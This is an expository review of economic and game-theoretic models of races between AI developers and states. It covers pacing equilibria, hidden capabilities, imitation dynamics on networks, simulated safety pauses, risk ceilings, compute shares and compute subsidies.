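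A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to wait for the laggard. If the lead were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the laggard would need a full unit of time to catch up. Slowing immediately would then be worth only 0.337 to the leader, even if the laggard was certain to slow down once it caught up, so the leader would rather race. This differs from the one-shot result that a wider gap permits more safety, because here the leader has to lose its lead before the laggard also slows down.

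Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But faster safety progress has a limited effect. When the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop.

### When the leader is already far above the threshold

A leader that pauses far above the threshold remains in danger, because its existing system is hazardous until safety catches up. The further above the threshold it is, the longer this takes. In the main example, where the hazard is proportional to that distance, two firms tied at 0.1 above the threshold would have to pause for 0.2 units of time, with about a 6 percent chance of a disaster during the pause. At 0.65 above, they would have to pause for 1.3 units, with about a 93 percent chance of a disaster.

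The paper's formulas imply that 0.65 is also roughly the height beyond which level firms stop pausing and race forever, because they will probably lose everything either way and racing brings in more profit first. A leader has a further reason not to pause, since it would also lose its lead while it waited. In this model, firms can agree to wait only if they start early enough. A government that counted the harm to everyone else might still want a pause at heights where the firms would refuse one.

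In another of the paper's examples, a leader slightly above the threshold races a little further and then pauses until the laggard and the threshold have caught up, so stopping immediately and never stopping are not always a leader's only options.

### Hidden capabilities

In the races described so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies develop and test models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, after which a new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to produce profits and danger.

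Suppose both firms keep pace with the threshold, and each threatens to race forever if it discovers that the other has sped up. If discovery is delayed, a firm can race unobserved and build a lead equal to 1 − g times the length of the delay. Once its rival finds out and starts to race, both move at full speed, so the lead is permanent.

In a variant of the main example where the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time at which firms can sustain pacing. A cheating firm could gain a lead of about 0.30 in that time, and with any longer delay it would benefit from cheating. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any delay, because neither would benefit from cheating even if its rival never responded. Below the lower cutoff, permanent joint pacing fails no matter how short the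 delay is. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms in the middle range can benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress.

Openness looks less favourable in the one-shot model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where a state can learn how close the race is but cannot respond to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, but they start level and know it, so disclosure can't give them an unwelcome surprise. Disclosure between real rivals could make a promise to slow down credible, but it could also reveal that the laggard is closer than the leader thought.

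### When waiting makes the technology safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft, models a race between two states in which the laggard can cause a disaster while still behind. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology and some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state at the top level can use the technology without danger. Below that level, it can wait or deploy what it has. The leader, one level above the laggard, can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. This version performs as well as the laggard's best and is less likely to cause a disaster. As in the 2013 model, a disaster harms both sides, and enmity determines how bad it is to lose.

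One of the paper's charts assumes that a state has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys its most advanced version, and a 1 percent chance if it deploys a version one level below its knowledge. If an attempt with the laggard's version, or the leader's equivalent, ends the race in a win or a disaster 14 percent of the time, the laggard has a 3 percent chance of winning with each attempt and the leader has a 13 percent chance.

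A laggard that otherwise expects to lose will accept an 11 percent chance of disaster for a 3 percent chance of victory if enmity is high enough. With an enmity of 0.9, victory is 0.9 better than defeat and disaster is only 0.1 worse. The chance of victory adds 0.027 to the laggard's expected payoff and the risk of disaster subtracts 0.011, so the laggard gambles. With an enmity of 0.3, the same attempt adds 0.009 and subtracts 0.077, so the laggard waits.

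With these numbers and the chart's slow rate of learning, the model gives a 41 percent chance of disaster when enmity is 0.9. If the laggard catches up first, the chance drops to 7 percent, because the laggard can then use the safer version too. When enmity is 0.3, the chance is about 7 percent in both cases, though very slightly lower if the gap remains.

A laggard too weak to have much chance of winning doesn't deploy, however hostile it is. A hostile laggard is therefore most dangerous at an intermediate distance behind the leader, where it is capable enough to win by gambling but not yet to compete safely. Helping it could make the race more dangerous at first and safer later. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't be used to estimate how wide the dangerous range is. The leader can respond to the danger by taking more risk itself, because winning quickly prevents the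 laggard from causing a disaster later.

Risk compensation can occur in this model too. In another of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits as well, and states that draw level use the weaker version. A safety improvement that cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make the whole race more dangerous. These strategies are the model's safest equilibria, so states that failed to coordinate on them could do worse.

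The main findings also hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. But the model assumes a fixed rate of research, so a state that is behind can't spend more to catch up or give up to save money.

### Racing because the rival seems careless

A developer may hurry because it thinks its rival would cause a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "Savior's Trap". In its model, two developers can each deploy a system at cost I, and the first to deploy gets the entire value V. A disaster would cause each developer harm D. A developer believes that its own system would be safe with probability p and its rival's with probability q.

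Deploying first is worth p × V − (1 − p) × D − I, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − q) × D. The difference is p × V − I + (p − q) × D. The last term, (p − q) × D, which the paper calls the saviour premium, is zero if the developer thinks both systems are equally safe. If the developer thinks its own system is safer, the premium is a further reason to deploy first and grows with the size of the feared disaster.

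Suppose deploying costs 10, and the developer gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 40 percent chance. Without the saviour premium, it would deploy first only if the prize were worth at least 20. If a disaster would cost it 50, a prize of 10 is enough. If a disaster would cost it 100, the developer would deploy even for a prize worth nothing, to stop its rival from deploying a system it considers less likely to be safe.

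If a developer correctly believes that its rival is less safe and about to deploy, deploying first lowers the risk. But both developers can believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them can be right. Each then has a reason to deploy sooner, which leaves less time for the research that would make its own system safe.

This argument compares going first with letting the rival go first, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys yet. It also assumes that the two developers are equally able to deploy at any moment, so neither has a lead to use. A leader whose rival is a year away from a working system can spend much of that year on safety before the rival's carelessness gives it a reason to hurry. The leader therefore risks falling into the trap mainly when its lead is nearly gone, or when it thinks the rival is closer than the rival really is.

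### Why the models disagree

The models' predictions about the laggard differ largely because of what it pays and earns during the race. In the patent models, research costs money and only the winner earns anything, so a laggard that can't get ahead should stop. Fudenberg and Koh make development free and let firms profit from every gain in capability, so their laggard never has a reason to stop. If they added a fixed running cost, a laggard far enough behind would probably quit too, because its profits would be too small to cover that cost. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard gains knowledge without effort and decides only whether to use a technology it does not yet understand.

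The models also differ on whether the laggard's haste is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard's system cannot cause a disaster, so its full-speed chase in the pacing pattern is harmless. If that system could cause one, the chase would add a risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* treats the laggard's system as more dangerous than the leader's when both states aim for the same performance, which is why the race can become safer when the laggard catches up.

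Finally, greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in the preemption model it does not prevent deployment and can even hasten it. This is because a leader that slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model lowers the hazard for as long as the laggard remains behind, whereas a developer that waits in the preemption model only lets its rival deploy instead. A real leader can reduce the danger by its own restraint when the laggard needs a long time to catch up, but the outcome depends more on the laggard's actions as that time shrinks.

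## Models of many developers who copy one another

The developers in the earlier models look ahead and choose their best reply to a rival. In evolutionary game theory, developers are assumed to have much less foresight and simply copy whoever is doing well. The field began in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price formalised contests between animals (Han, 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). A successful strategy spreads through offspring among animals and through imitation among companies.

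### How a strategy spreads

Han and colleagues study a population of 100 developers who race against each other in pairs. Each developer has a strategy, and its success is its average payoff across these races. From time to time, a developer compares itself with another chosen at random. It copies the other's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly success attracts imitators. At a β of 0.1, a developer copies an equally successful one half the time, one that earns 10 more 73 percent of the time, and one that earns 30 more 95 percent of the time. Occasionally a developer tries a random strategy, so a strategy that has died out can return. The model calculates the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

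### The race game and its two thresholds

In each round of a race between two developers, each one either takes safety precautions, which reduces its payoff by 1, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The two share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it earned, and one that skips them half the time has half that risk. A developer caught skipping precautions gets no benefit for that round.

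The population can contain three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move.

In the 100-round race described earlier, s is 1.5. The prize is worth 100 per round to a safe developer that wins alone and 150 to an unsafe one, which finishes sooner. Counting only the prize, which dwarfs the other benefits, the average payoffs per round are:

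| Strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe, no risk of disaster | 150 | 75 |
| Unsafe, 60% risk | 60 | 30 |
| Unsafe, 90% risk | 15 | 7.5 |

Each developer earns 50 if everyone is safe and 75 × (1 − r) if everyone is unsafe. Developers are therefore collectively better off being safe when r is above 1/3, or more generally when r is above 1 − 1/s.

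Safe development spreads on its own only when the risk r is much higher. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one averages 112.5 × (1 − r). The safe developer does better only if r is above 0.78, or in general above 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues use this half-and-half comparison because, in a large population, it determines which strategy can more easily take over.

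When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. At a risk of 60 percent, for example, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one against either kind of rival, so imitation lowers everyone's payoff from 50 to 30. Han and colleagues conclude that only this middle range needs regulation. Above it, safe behaviour spreads without regulation, and below it, they argue, forcing developers to be safe would make them worse off.

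The upper threshold marks a tendency, and the outcome also depends on the share of developers who are safe at the start. The payoffs in the table imply that at a risk of 70 percent, safety has the higher payoff only once about 82 percent of developers are safe. At a risk of 90 percent, it does so once 18 percent are safe.

The lower threshold is a weak guide for a regulator. It counts only the developers' payoffs, so a regulator would have reason to require precautions at lower risks if the race could harm anyone else. It also depends on measuring payoffs per round, which rewards finishing early even when everyone does so. If developers cared about their total winnings from one race, they would be better off if everyone developed safely whenever the risk was above zero, and safety would spread by itself at risks above 67 percent instead of 78 percent.

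### More teams, shared disasters and longer races

With five teams in each race instead of two, the lower threshold stays at 33 percent but the upper one rises to 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team wins.

Han and colleagues report that both thresholds also stay the same when a disaster takes away the safe rival's payoff as well as the unsafe developer's. But this result depends on an enmity close to 1, which leaves a safe developer that has lost a short race with almost no payoff to take away.

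The conditionally safe strategy does not help in a short race either. By the time a developer using it responds, an unsafe rival is half a step ahead and stays there. Fernández Domingos and Han, who also had people play a version of the game, add a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. In their model, always being unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10 percent, the new strategy does best at 60 percent, and the conditionally safe one does best at 90 percent. Once every developer uses the new strategy, they behave just as if they were all using the always unsafe one, because developers that all start unsafe and copy each other never become safe.

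Conditional safety matters much more when the race is long. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and a developer that retaliates can deny its rival most of the gain from being unsafe. If unsafe behaviour is never discovered, the formulas of Han and colleagues imply that conditional safety spreads when the risk is above 25 percent, although safety is collectively better for developers only above 50 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers are more careful than is good for their own profits, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that range, which again leaves out everyone who isn't a developer.

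### When a few developers have most of the connections

In the models above, any developer can race against and copy any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place developers on a network, where each one races against its neighbours and can copy only them. They compare four arrangements:

- a fully connected population of 100 developers;
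- a square grid of 1,024, each with four neighbours;
- a network of 1,000 in which newcomers prefer to link to developers that already have many links;
- a similar network of 1,000 in which a developer's neighbours are often neighbours of each other as well.

The last two are scale-free networks, in which most developers have few connections and a few, called hubs, have many. Developers have four connections on average, as on the grid. Each developer starts as always safe or always unsafe at random, and its success is the sum of its payoffs against all its neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free type and ran 25 simulations on each. They set β to 1, so even a modest difference in payoff makes copying almost certain.

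The grid gave nearly the same results as the fully connected population. The scale-free networks had much less unsafe behaviour in the short race, especially the one with many shared neighbours. They narrowed the range of risks at which regulation is needed but did not eliminate it. The improvement was greatest towards the upper end of that range, with little or none near the lower end.

An invented example with the payoffs from the table shows how hubs can have this effect. At a risk of 60 percent, a safe hub with 40 neighbours, half of them safe, earns 20 × 50 = 1,000. An unsafe developer with only two neighbours earns at most 120, so the hub's neighbours copy the hub. Once they are all safe, it earns 2,000. An unsafe hub with the same neighbours starts higher, at 1,800, but its neighbours copy it too, and its payoff falls to 1,200. If it then compares itself with the safe hub, it has reason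 to switch.

The same process is much weaker when the risk is 40 percent. At a risk of 60 percent, the unsafe hub falls behind a safe hub with safe neighbours once a third of its own neighbours are unsafe. At 40 percent, it falls behind only when almost nine in ten are unsafe, and by then unsafe behaviour may have spread too far.

The hub is influential in this example because its payoffs are added up. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, the scale-free networks behaved almost like the grid. With that change, the safe hub in the example would earn 50 per race and the small unsafe developer up to 60, so nobody would have a reason to copy the hub.

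Adding up payoffs in this way treats a hub with 40 neighbours as running 40 separate races, each with its own prize. This could describe a company that competes in many product markets, but it does not fit a race to build one decisive system, which has only one prize however many rivals the winner has.

### Making a few developers safe first

Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested making some developers permanently safe, whatever their neighbours did, starting with the best-connected developers (the hubs) and moving on to less connected ones. In the short race, at a risk of 50 percent, unsafe behaviour fell sharply as they converted the hubs, fell less as they converted the next group, and then levelled off. When they converted the same best-connected 10 percent in reverse order, the sharp early fall disappeared. In a fully connected population, making 10 percent of developers permanently safe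 had very little effect on the rest.

The effect was even stronger in the long race. Hubs in that race tend to be unsafe without intervention, but making only the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where unsafe behaviour would have brought developers higher payoffs. In the short race at a risk of 10 percent, where unsafe behaviour also brings higher payoffs, converting hubs reduced it only gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore see targeting a few hubs as a fairly cheap precaution when a regulator does not know how dangerous a short race is.

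A regulator could use this result by applying safety rules first to the developers that others race against and imitate most. But in the simulations, a hub that becomes safe keeps all its connections, whereas a real company under stricter rules might lose customers and partners to its rivals, and with them its influence. Some unsafe behaviour also remained in further simulations, where Cimpeanu and colleagues made a tenth of the hubs permanently safe and raised their payoffs so high that neighbours would always imitate them. This improved safety only slightly more than making the hubs safe without raising their payoffs.

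In these models, a developer's payoff includes the average loss from disasters, so an unsafe strategy looks less successful even before a disaster happens. Real companies see only what has happened so far. If disasters are rare, an unsafe company will usually look successful, and others may copy it even at levels of risk where the models predict that safety would spread.

Regulators could instead change the speeds themselves. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers slow down a rival that has been unsafe, though doing so also slows the safe developers somewhat. If the sanction is severe enough to stop both, the unsafe developer never reaches the prize. For a speed advantage of 1.5, the risk at which safety spreads then falls from 78 to 33 percent, which eliminates the whole middle range.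 But sanctions can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem. Han also suggests avoiding it by punishing only developers that voluntarily commit to safety and then break their commitment.

### Unequal connections and unequal speeds

The developers in Cimpeanu and colleagues' networks differ in how many neighbours they have, but not in capability. Developers that make the same safety choice move at the same speed. A hub, which is a developer with many neighbours, has no head start, extra chips or better researchers. The finding that races are safer on scale-free networks is therefore not evidence that a gap between leader and laggard makes a race safer.

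Recent work has not filled this gap. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses language models to play the companies. It extends the game to more than two companies but gives them all the same two speeds. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists differences between agents and dynamics between AI owners among the challenges modellers still face.

The rules of the race game suggest what unequal speeds might change. Suppose that the leader is 1.2 times as fast as the laggard when both take precautions, and that skipping precautions still makes either of them 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe laggard would overtake a safe leader. Since the laggard gets almost nothing if it loses, it would skip precautions at almost any risk, and the leader could win only by doing the same. If the leader were twice as fast, it would win safely whatever the laggard did, and it would gain from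 skipping precautions only when the risk was below 33 percent. In this extension, a speed advantage makes the leader safer only if it is larger than the speed the laggard can gain by skipping precautions.

Imitation would also become less reliable if developers worked at different speeds. When all developers are alike, a strategy that works for one works for another in the same position. But a leader that is twice as fast can succeed with full precautions, while a laggard that copied them would still lose. If laggards notice that the leader owes its success to speed, they have little reason to copy its precautions.

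## Simulations of how much of a lead can be spent on safety

The models described so far measure a lead in units of capability or in steps. A government deciding whether to slow its developers needs to know how many months it has and how much safer using them would make it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan simulates both for a leading country and a laggard. The simulation covers the takeoff, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The laggard always develops at full speed, while the leader can slow down or pause.

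### Where the numbers come from

The scenario's 18-month takeoff and 75 percent risk of catastrophe are example numbers, not measurements, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which proposes US regulations. It estimates that limits on each company's risk could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. It also estimates that the US leads China by 4 to 8 months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

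Gan adds further assumptions, for example that computing power doubles every six months. Gan fitted the benefit of a month of safety research so that a leader without rivals that paused for a year at the start, with ordinary safety research, would cut its risk from 75 to 40 percent. But the AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a system of risk limits, so Gan is applying it to a different policy. Gan also reports using AI software to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and then checking the output.

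### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader stops. Let G be the gap, a the capability the laggard gains each month from its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap it closes each month through diffusion. The laggard therefore advances at a speed of a + δ × G, which falls as the gap closes. If a is constant, the laggard catches up in ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δ × G / a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops.

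If the laggard kept pace with the leader until the leader stopped, the raw lead is G / (a + δ × G) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u. This ratio is 1 without diffusion and grows as diffusion matters more. A raw lead of six months becomes a catch-up time of 12 months when the ratio is 2. This requires u to be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the laggard's progress when the leader stops.

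The table follows this case from a gap of 100 units, with diffusion closing 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The laggard covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In the full simulation, the laggard's own research speeds up as its computing power and capability grow, so Gan fits a slightly lower diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month.

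How much diffusion matters depends on the judgments made about the catch-up time and the raw lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months, diffusion must supply 94 percent of the laggard's initial progress when the raw lead is 4 months, but only 58 percent when it is 8 months. Both leads are within the AI Futures Project's range.

### A leader that slows without stopping

A leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the laggard does through its own research. Diffusion can't carry the laggard past the leader, because it stops once the two are level. In the example above, the leader would need to advance at least 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of its original speed. At 3 units a month, it would lose its lead after about 27 months.

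However, a leader that slows down can stay ahead and still have less time to react. If the leader in the example halved its speed, the gap would shrink towards 37 units. The laggard would never overtake it at that speed, but the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 7, so the leader could no longer pause for a year without being overtaken.

Gan's threshold is very low in terms of computing power. At the same capability and date, the laggard's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match that speed with 1.7 percent of its usual research computing, or about 0.86 percent of all its chips. If the leader used only 0.5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the laggard would overtake it after about 20 months.

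### Rules for the leader when the laggard keeps racing

A leader can be far above the overtaking threshold and still make the world less safe by slowing down, because the laggard's AI can also cause a catastrophe. In Gan, both countries face the same hazards at the same capability, but the laggard learns about safety half as fast. In the main version, the danger from both countries ends when either completes the takeoff, for example because the winner uses its AI to disarm the other's. The last column of the table drops this assumption and counts the danger until both have completed it.

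| What the leader does | Global risk of catastrophe | Part from the leader's AI | Part from the laggard's AI | Global risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67 | 13 | 99% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49 | 47 | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51 | 36 | 97% |
| Raises safety to 25% of computing, taken from customers | 57% | 41 | 16 | 99% |
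| Limits research to 5% and raises safety to 25% | 41% | 11 | 31 | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months to serve customers | 71% | 53 | 18 | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 19 | 10 | 94% |

The parts are in percentage points and don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

The two rules that do worst in the table both reduce the leader's own risk over the takeoff. It falls from 75 percent to 65 percent with the risk ceiling, and to 68 percent if the leader's researchers can use only models from a fixed number of months earlier. But global risk rises, because both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff.

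Early in the takeoff the monthly hazard is low, so a ceiling lets the leader advance quickly, and the laggard learns from its progress. The ceiling slows the leader sharply once its systems are highly capable. The laggard, which has no ceiling and less safety knowledge, then narrows the gap, and both countries spend a long time with very dangerous systems. The shortest catch-up time is 1.5 months. Restricting researchers to older models has a similar effect, since using an old model is a greater handicap when new ones are improving fast.

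Capping research at 5 percent of compute and giving safety 25 percent is an example of what Gan calls a compute floor, because it sets minimum shares for customers and safety. It slows the leader from the start. Under Gan's formulas, the takeoff lasts about 33 months instead of 18, and the leader learns about safety 1.6 times as fast. The laggard also has less to copy in the early months, but its AI still accounts for about three quarters of the remaining risk.

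This result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view of when to slow down. The project prefers a risk ceiling to fixed shares of computing power because most of the extra time from fixed shares comes while AI is less capable, and time with more capable AI is worth more for safety research. It recognises that slowing early may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models. It also proposes relaxing the ceiling if China speeds up. Gan simulates a fixed ceiling, so the 97 percent applies to a government that keeps its ceiling whatever the laggard does.

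Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a risk ceiling fixes the hazard but lets the length of the delay vary. A regulator can therefore promise both a ceiling and a deadline only if it knows a lower limit on how productive safety research will be. A lagging developer that keeps racing imposes a deadline even if the regulator hasn't promised one.

The warning about ceilings also depends on what happens after the winner finishes. If both countries must complete the takeoff, a ceiling leaves the risk at 99 percent, the same as in a race, and using older models lowers the risk slightly. In the main version, slowing the leader is so harmful partly because it prolongs the danger from the laggard.

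In the table, how the leader uses its computing power matters as much as how many months it gives up. A year's pause lowers the global risk to 71 percent if the leader uses its chips to serve customers, and to 29 percent if it uses them for safety research. Moving chips from customers to safety without slowing research at all lowers the risk to 57 percent, and the leader loses revenue but keeps its full lead.

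### Slowing the laggard's research or slowing diffusion

A government can also try to gain time by slowing the laggard. It can restrict the laggard's access to chips, which slows the laggard's own research, or protect the leader's models and methods from theft and copying, which slows diffusion. For small changes, each 1 percent cut in the laggard's own research lengthens the catch-up time by 1 percent of the raw lead, and each 1 percent cut in diffusion lengthens it by 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead.

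With a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, slowing either the laggard's research or diffusion by 10 percent gains about 0.6 months. If the raw lead is 8 months, slowing the laggard's research gains twice as much as slowing diffusion by the same percentage. If it is 4 months, slowing diffusion gains twice as much. The AI Futures Project's range is therefore too wide to determine which policy is better.

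Gan also simulates larger changes. Cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months, halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time to extend its safety pause, the global risk falls from 29 to 24 percent in the first two cases and to 18 percent with slower diffusion. These cuts differ in size, and Gan doesn't model what they would cost or whether they are feasible, so the figures don't show that security is a better investment than chip controls.

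Slower development might leave the leading country further ahead by the time AI becomes superhuman, if that country also improved its security. The AI Futures Project notes that US companies are far from secure against other states, so China could obtain superhuman AI right after a US company built it.

Another option is to help the laggard with safety, which is most useful if the leader has also slowed down. If both countries must finish the takeoff and the laggard learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk in a full-speed race would fall only from 99 to 94 percent. With the leader's 12-month safety pause, the risk would fall from 94 to 62 percent, or to 47 percent if the laggard instead kept its slower learning but adopted half of the leader's safety progress.

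### One laboratory's restraint against a common rule

A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its market to domestic rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three laboratories that start level and have no foreign rival. Each chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research throughout the takeoff. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three.

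When the laboratories race, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. A shared rule that maximises their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06 percent share, the risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from the common rule. Gan's formulas imply that this laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Each rival then faces one serious competitor instead of two, which makes extra speed worth a little less, so the rivals slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. If they hadn't slowed down, the formulas imply that the risk would have been about 61 percent.

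A laboratory that shows more modest restraint keeps a better chance of winning but reduces the risk less. If it cuts its research share to 10 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 68 percent and its chance of winning falls to about 19 percent. A rule holding every laboratory to 10 percent would reduce the risk to 52 percent. Rivals might even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize were smaller than Gan assumes.

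The 0.06 percent share is extreme because the laboratories' payoffs exclude revenue earned along the way. If the rule can delay the takeoff by at most a year, the best share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent. A foreign laggard would rule out the extreme share anyway. With the laggard from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leading country would lose its lead after about 14 months. Among constant research shares with ordinary safety spending, 2.5 percent best balances delay and global risk, which is then 57 percent.

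Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces risk less, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories raise their research share from 50 percent to the maximum of 75 percent. The risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their speed. Gan expects the same limitation in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

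### When every laboratory publishes its findings

In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. The laboratories then advance together, so none can improve its odds by working faster. Each one also takes the whole danger into account, because its research moves every laboratory's systems closer to the dangerous levels. The laboratories therefore choose the same average research share as under the common rule, without anyone imposing it. If the contest were removed but the laboratories kept their findings private, the research share would be 0.33 percent and the risk would be 12 percent.

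Real publication would be slower and less complete. Under Gan's formula, a delay of six months would still multiply the publishing laboratory's odds against a rival by almost 1.6, and private research would bring back some of the competition. Publication also speeds up diffusion to foreign laggards, which this model leaves out. A policy that calms the race at home could therefore leave the leading country less time for safety. Gan hasn't combined the two models, which would be necessary to find out which effect is larger.

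### Results that fail when the inputs change

The value of delay depends entirely on what developers learn during it. If safety research added no knowledge, racing laboratories would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leader can still pause for about 12 months, but global risk with the pause is 49 percent instead of 29 percent. The best time to begin the pause is then almost 15 months into the takeoff instead of at its start.

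Gan sets the value of a head start so that racing laboratories choose a research share of 50 percent, but no value produces this choice if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. With the original value, the laboratories choose the maximum share of 95 percent if the takeoff lasts 12 months or less. The takeoff could easily be this short, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts of its length range from 9 to 18 months. Fitting the value also fails if a year's pause would leave a risk above about 49 percent.

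Laboratories race partly because they are in a contest and partly because they ignore the danger their research poses to others. The contest accounts for a larger share of the added risk when the danger is higher. At a full-speed risk of 75 percent, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it once each laboratory already takes the full danger of its own research into account closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the average is 44 percent, so most of the difference comes from laboratories ignoring the danger to others. Below about 12 percent, they would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be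 higher than in those general estimates.

The advantage of a common rule over racing is more robust. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

### Changing the price of computing power

Gan treats the growth of computing power as given. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers decide how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, each developer can independently cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses. The model isn't calibrated to a timetable, and Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving many numerical cases rather than proving them.

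When developers are identical, cheaper computing power can make them safer or more dangerous, depending on how quickly safety becomes harder as performance improves. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and that each developer starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Both developers then quadruple the computing power they use for each purpose. If the odds of avoiding disaster fall with the square root of performance, the extra safety effort more than compensates, and each developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85 percent. If the odds fall with performance raised to the power of 1.5, the chance drops to 74 percent, so a higher price for computing power would make the race safer.

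Giving one developer cheaper computing power has a different effect, because it changes the gap between developers. A large enough subsidy brings the risk close to zero, since the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk by encouraging the developer to compete harder. The result for large subsidies is based on the assumption that developers value performance only for winning. A developer that wanted more capable AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on capability instead of safety.

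Jensen and colleagues also compare subsidies for two developers when one is twice as good at turning computing power into performance. The subsidy halves the price. If safety becomes much harder as performance improves, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one, because it relieves the stronger one of competitive pressure. In the most severe cases, though, giving no subsidy is safer still. If safety does not become much harder, helping the weaker developer is better, because a wider gap would lead the weaker one to cut corners.

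Subsidising the more careful developer is not reliably safe either. It works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes that safety is extremely easy. When their beliefs differ only slightly, subsidising the more careful developer can do more harm than subsidising its rival by the same amount. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often better. That developer responds more strongly to competition, so a lead makes it more careful, while its worried rival gives up less safety to keep up. All these subsidies are for computing power that the developer can use as it likes. Jensen and colleagues leave discounts that require a certain level of safety to later research.

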